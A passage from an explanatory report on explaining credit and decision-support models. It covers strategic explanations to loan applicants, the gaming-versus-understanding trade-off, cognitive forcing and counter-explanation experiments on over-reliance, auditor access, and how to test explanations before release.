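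In tests on data from 1.3 million LendingClub loans and 30,000 credit card holders, with simulated responses, the method consistently earned the lender more than giving no explanations or the easiest ones. In one example, a student had a 16 per cent predicted risk of default. Following the easiest explanation, she would cut her monthly card bill by about $150 and limit high spending to two months in six, which would lower her predicted risk to 13 per cent. Following the chosen explanation, she would cut the bill by about $400 and limit high spending to one month, which would lower the risk to 11 per cent.

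The advantage held when some applicants also learned a second target at random and followed whichever suited them better. But the chosen explanations favoured the largest age groups, and none helped credit card holders over 60 until the researchers reserved a share of the targets for each group.

On the credit card data, choosing explanations well wasn't enough to make most people improve, partly because nobody can erase a record of overdue payments. More people improved when the lender also changed its decisions. But that can mean refusing people who would otherwise be approved, as in an example Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez use in a proof. Ten per cent of applicants are certain to repay, 80 per cent have a 50 per cent chance, and the rest have a 40 per cent chance. The lender gains on average from anyone whose chance of repaying is above 10 per cent, so it would otherwise approve them all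 and gain an average of 0.44 per applicant. If it instead refuses everyone who isn't certain to repay and tells them how to become so, they all do, and its average gain rises to 0.9.

Nine in ten applicants now have to make a change they didn't need before, which costs them 0.3 or 0.4 of what the loan is worth to them. The lender also has a reason to hide easier routes, because its gain would fall to 0.5 if it told people that a 50 per cent chance was enough.

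A bigger problem is that the method rules out gaming by assumption. It treats the probability of repayment for a given set of features as fixed, so it assumes that a borrower who reaches the target becomes as safe as the people who were already there. If the target were low utilisation, a borrower could reach it by getting a higher card limit, and the method would count that as an improvement. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that this assumption will often fail. A lender would therefore need to choose features that cause repayment before it could rely on the method to choose explanations.

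### Making people think before they accept advice

A loan officer who receives a model's advice needs a reason to check it. Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that it works because people can no longer save effort by skipping the thinking.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 online participants. Each saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others had to either make their own decision first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

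| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole replacement right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's whole replacement | – | 30% | 26% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance when people chose what to remove. Over-reliance for the whole replacement fell from 30 to 26 per cent, but that drop could easily be chance. People still caught far fewer mistakes with forcing than with no AI. The researchers found no significant differences among deciding first, clicking and waiting.

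Overall accuracy in choosing the ingredient to remove was about the same with forcing (57 per cent) as when the explanation appeared at once (56 per cent). These averages imply that, with forcing, accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent on questions the AI got right. This rough calculation suggests that people caught more errors but also rejected some good advice.

Users may also resist the designs that protect them. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and the more they liked or trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design by customer ratings could therefore choose one that helps users catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

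Other evidence on having people decide before they see the AI's answer is mixed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes one study, by Green and Chen, in which deciding first improved decisions, and another, by Fogliato and colleagues, in which it made people agree with the AI less. Less agreement helps only if the answers people reject are mostly wrong. In the dermatology study, physicians were worse at resisting errors when they saw the AI's answer first. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a study of 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice in psychiatric judgements of violence risk.

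The wording of a prompt can matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts for people reviewing AI-written plans. People missed errors most often with "what if" prompts and least often with prompts about assumptions, although the difference was small.

The most obvious drawback is lost time. A 30-second wait on each application adds 50 minutes to the day of a loan officer who reviews 100. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that employers may prefer a tool without the delay, and that people may learn to click through a familiar prompt without thinking. Most experiments last a single session, so they can't show whether the benefit lasts.

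### Showing part of the explanation

Another way to make people think is to leave part of the explanation for them to work out. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested answer with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

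People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and fewest with full ones. This fits the maze experiments, in which people caught more errors when a highlighted route made checking easy. Withholding half of such an explanation forces people to think, but it also removes information they could have used to check. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from explanations, so this remedy may help least with people who are least inclined to check.

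Partial explanations might do better than full ones that are persuasive but hard to check, such as the written explanations of skin photographs, but these two experiments didn't test that.

### Arguing against the AI's own answer

Cognitive forcing still leaves people with an explanation of only one answer, which *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested when to show counter-explanations, which give reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong.

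Each participant in the study answered 30 questions. Lay people chose between two answers to science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. Participants first answered each question without the AI, then saw its answer and confidence and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

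The researchers therefore showed a supporting explanation when trust was below 5 and a counter-explanation when it was above 8. They measured "inappropriate reliance" as the share of wrong advice people accepted plus the share of right advice they rejected, counting only cases where the person and the AI had first disagreed. Supporting explanations reduced this total by 9 to 38 per cent when trust was low, and counter-explanations reduced it by 19 to 36 per cent when trust was high. The headline figure of "up to 38%" applies only to low-trust moments in the most favourable setting.

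A smaller test used a real language model, with 30 people in each group.

| | No change | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers correct, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Always showing the same explanations worked less well than adapting them, and sometimes did harm. For example, constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate. But part of the benefit of adapting explanations may have come from slowing people down, because participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering when they received a supporting explanation. In a separate test, a 10-second pause after the advice, without any explanation, reduced over-reliance among people with high trust.

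The method also needs information that a workplace rarely has. A loan officer won't learn for months whether a borrower repays, and she may not want to rate her trust after every case. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour, their best estimate correlated only at about 0.5 with the ratings. They also warn that a company that knows how much people trust its advice could manipulate them, since it would know when they were least likely to question it.

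### Giving people evidence they can check

An explanation can point to evidence the reader can inspect. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, with two source documents one click away. Some also read an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

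Participants rated the documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, and those who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations instead. The people most at risk of over-reliance may therefore be the least likely to check the evidence. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues review, people opened an answer's sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time, so listing sources may reassure people who never read them.

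Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed alongside 16 AI agents. Teams answered first, then saw two agents' suggestions, confidence and reasons. Teams dropped wrong answers 12 per cent more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question. The researchers didn't assign these explanations at random, so better agents may simply have cited more clues. Players also relied on poor signs of a correct answer, such as quotations in the explanation, when coherent reasoning was a better guide.

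The tournament also shows a risk of deciding first. Teams missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to benefit from correct suggestions, while wrong suggestions misled them 1.7 per cent of the time. Under-reliance rose to 64.5 per cent when an AI agreed with the team's own wrong answer. Once people have committed to an answer, they may welcome any support for it and ignore better advice.

### Explaining only when the AI is confident

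If explanations make people accept more of an AI's answers, a designer could show explanations only when the AI is likely to be right. This works if the AI's confidence is well calibrated, meaning answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. If the AI is overconfident, users would see persuasive explanations for many of its mistakes.

An AI whose confidence is well calibrated on average can still be overconfident in the cases where its advice matters. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence, and 90 are right. A loan officer already agrees with 80 of the answers, and 79 of those are right. On the other 20, where advice could change her mind, only 11 are right. If explanations persuaded her to accept all 20, they would help her 11 times and mislead her 9 times, although the AI's stated confidence would lead her to expect 18 right answers.

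Similarly, Gor and colleagues found that when players and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to decide who was right worked little better than chance. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

Srinivasan and Thomason got their largest gains from supporting explanations when the AI was overconfident. This is consistent with the preceding point because they showed those explanations when people's trust was low, regardless of the AI's confidence, so the explanations mostly corrected a tendency to reject good advice.

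Withholding explanations in uncertain cases has another drawback for the people affected by the decisions. A refused applicant whose case was close has the most reason to look for an error, but would not receive an explanation.

### One refusal, explained three ways

The lender in the earlier loan example could tell the applicant very different amounts about its refusal.

| What the lender tells her | What she can game | What she may misunderstand | What she can contest |
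|---|---|---|---|
| "Your credit record did not meet our standard" | Very little, unless she guesses well | Which parts of her record counted | Nothing specific |
| "You would have qualified with low utilisation" | Utilisation, by asking for a higher card limit | That her late payments didn't matter | A wrong utilisation figure |
| The full rule, with her data | Any feature she can change cheaply | That the features cause default, or that each penalty applies separately | Any wrong entry, and the rule itself |

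The vague reason protects the lender best from gaming but helps the applicant least, and US law wouldn't allow it as the only explanation of a credit refusal. The single change is easy to act on, but it gives her a loophole and no reason to check whether the late payments are really hers. The full rule lets her find every error, but also every loophole.

Preventing people from gaming a model conflicts with helping them understand it, because gaming and understanding draw on the same knowledge. Researchers often test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its decisions on new cases. An applicant who can do that can also look for the application that would pass with the least effort. Ambiguous announcements like those Hikri and Rosenfeld propose prevent gaming because people can't predict the decision.

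But the table would change if the lender used different features. If it scored the balance owed, the single change shown to her would be to repay debt, and she would have no easy way to game it. If it also verified her income and assets, even the full rule would reveal few loopholes. Like a benefits agency, the lender could also show her the entries it used to score her but not their weights, so that she could spot a late payment that belongs to someone else.

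The remedies for over-reliance cause less conflict, because they usually give information to the model's user, such as a loan officer, rather than to the applicant. The conflict returns if the officer passes that information to applicants, as officials may have done with Colombia's poverty score, or if the same person is both the subject and the user, as when an applicant asks the lender's chatbot how to improve her chances.

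### Different explanations for different people

The lender can give different people different explanations. An auditor could get the full model, its training data and past decisions, and the ability to run the model on changed inputs. A loan officer could get evidence for checking each case. The applicant could get her own data, the main reasons for the refusal and a change that would make her a safer borrower. This division makes sense because an auditor has nothing to gain by gaming the model.

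Giving an auditor full access to the model can't replace giving applicants reasons for its decisions. An auditor can discover that the model treats women worse than men, but only the applicant knows that the missed payment recorded in her file is an error.

The arrangement also depends on the auditor's independence. If the lender chooses and pays the auditor, it can replace one who finds too many faults. If it also chooses the files, it can leave out those likely to reveal faults. Even an honest auditor may miss a problem if the contract covers only a small check, as in the cherry-picking experiment.

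Applicants who receive only limited reasons can't easily discover what an auditor missed. A lender that wants to keep its rule secret from applicants should therefore have to accept an auditor it can't dismiss, who chooses which cases to examine and can report problems to a regulator.

### Testing an explanation before release

A lender can test whether an explanation helps people understand its model by showing two groups the same decisions, only one with explanations, and asking both to predict the model's decisions on new applicants. The new cases should include changes to two features at once, in case the features interact. Readers should also be able to answer "cannot tell", as in Xuan and colleagues' study, and say how sure they are, because confident wrong predictions are a sign of false understanding.

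An explanation shouldn't pass a test only because readers can accurately predict the model's outputs. Someone who read the misleading explanation of the biased bail model could have predicted most of the model's outputs without learning that it used race and gender. Testers should therefore include pairs of cases that differ only in a sensitive feature, and ask readers which features the model uses.

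People who receive a model's advice need another test, because someone can predict a model perfectly without knowing when it is wrong. The lender can run the standard over-reliance experiment with its loan officers on past applications whose outcomes it knows, and add a group that gets no advice. Without such a group, the forcing designs in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment would have looked like a clear success.

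The test also needs enough cases in which the model's advice is wrong. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 64 to 48 per cent, the lender would need about 150 independent judgements of wrong advice in each group. If each officer judged three such cases, each group would need at least 50 officers, and probably more, because judgements by the same officer tend to be similar. Past loans leave out applicants whom the lender refused, so the lender can't easily test whether officers would catch a mistaken refusal.

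Before giving applicants an explanation, the lender should also ask people to use it to find the easiest way to qualify. If most of them suggest repaying debt, the lender has some reason to release the explanation, but if they suggest asking for a higher card limit, it should fix the feature first.
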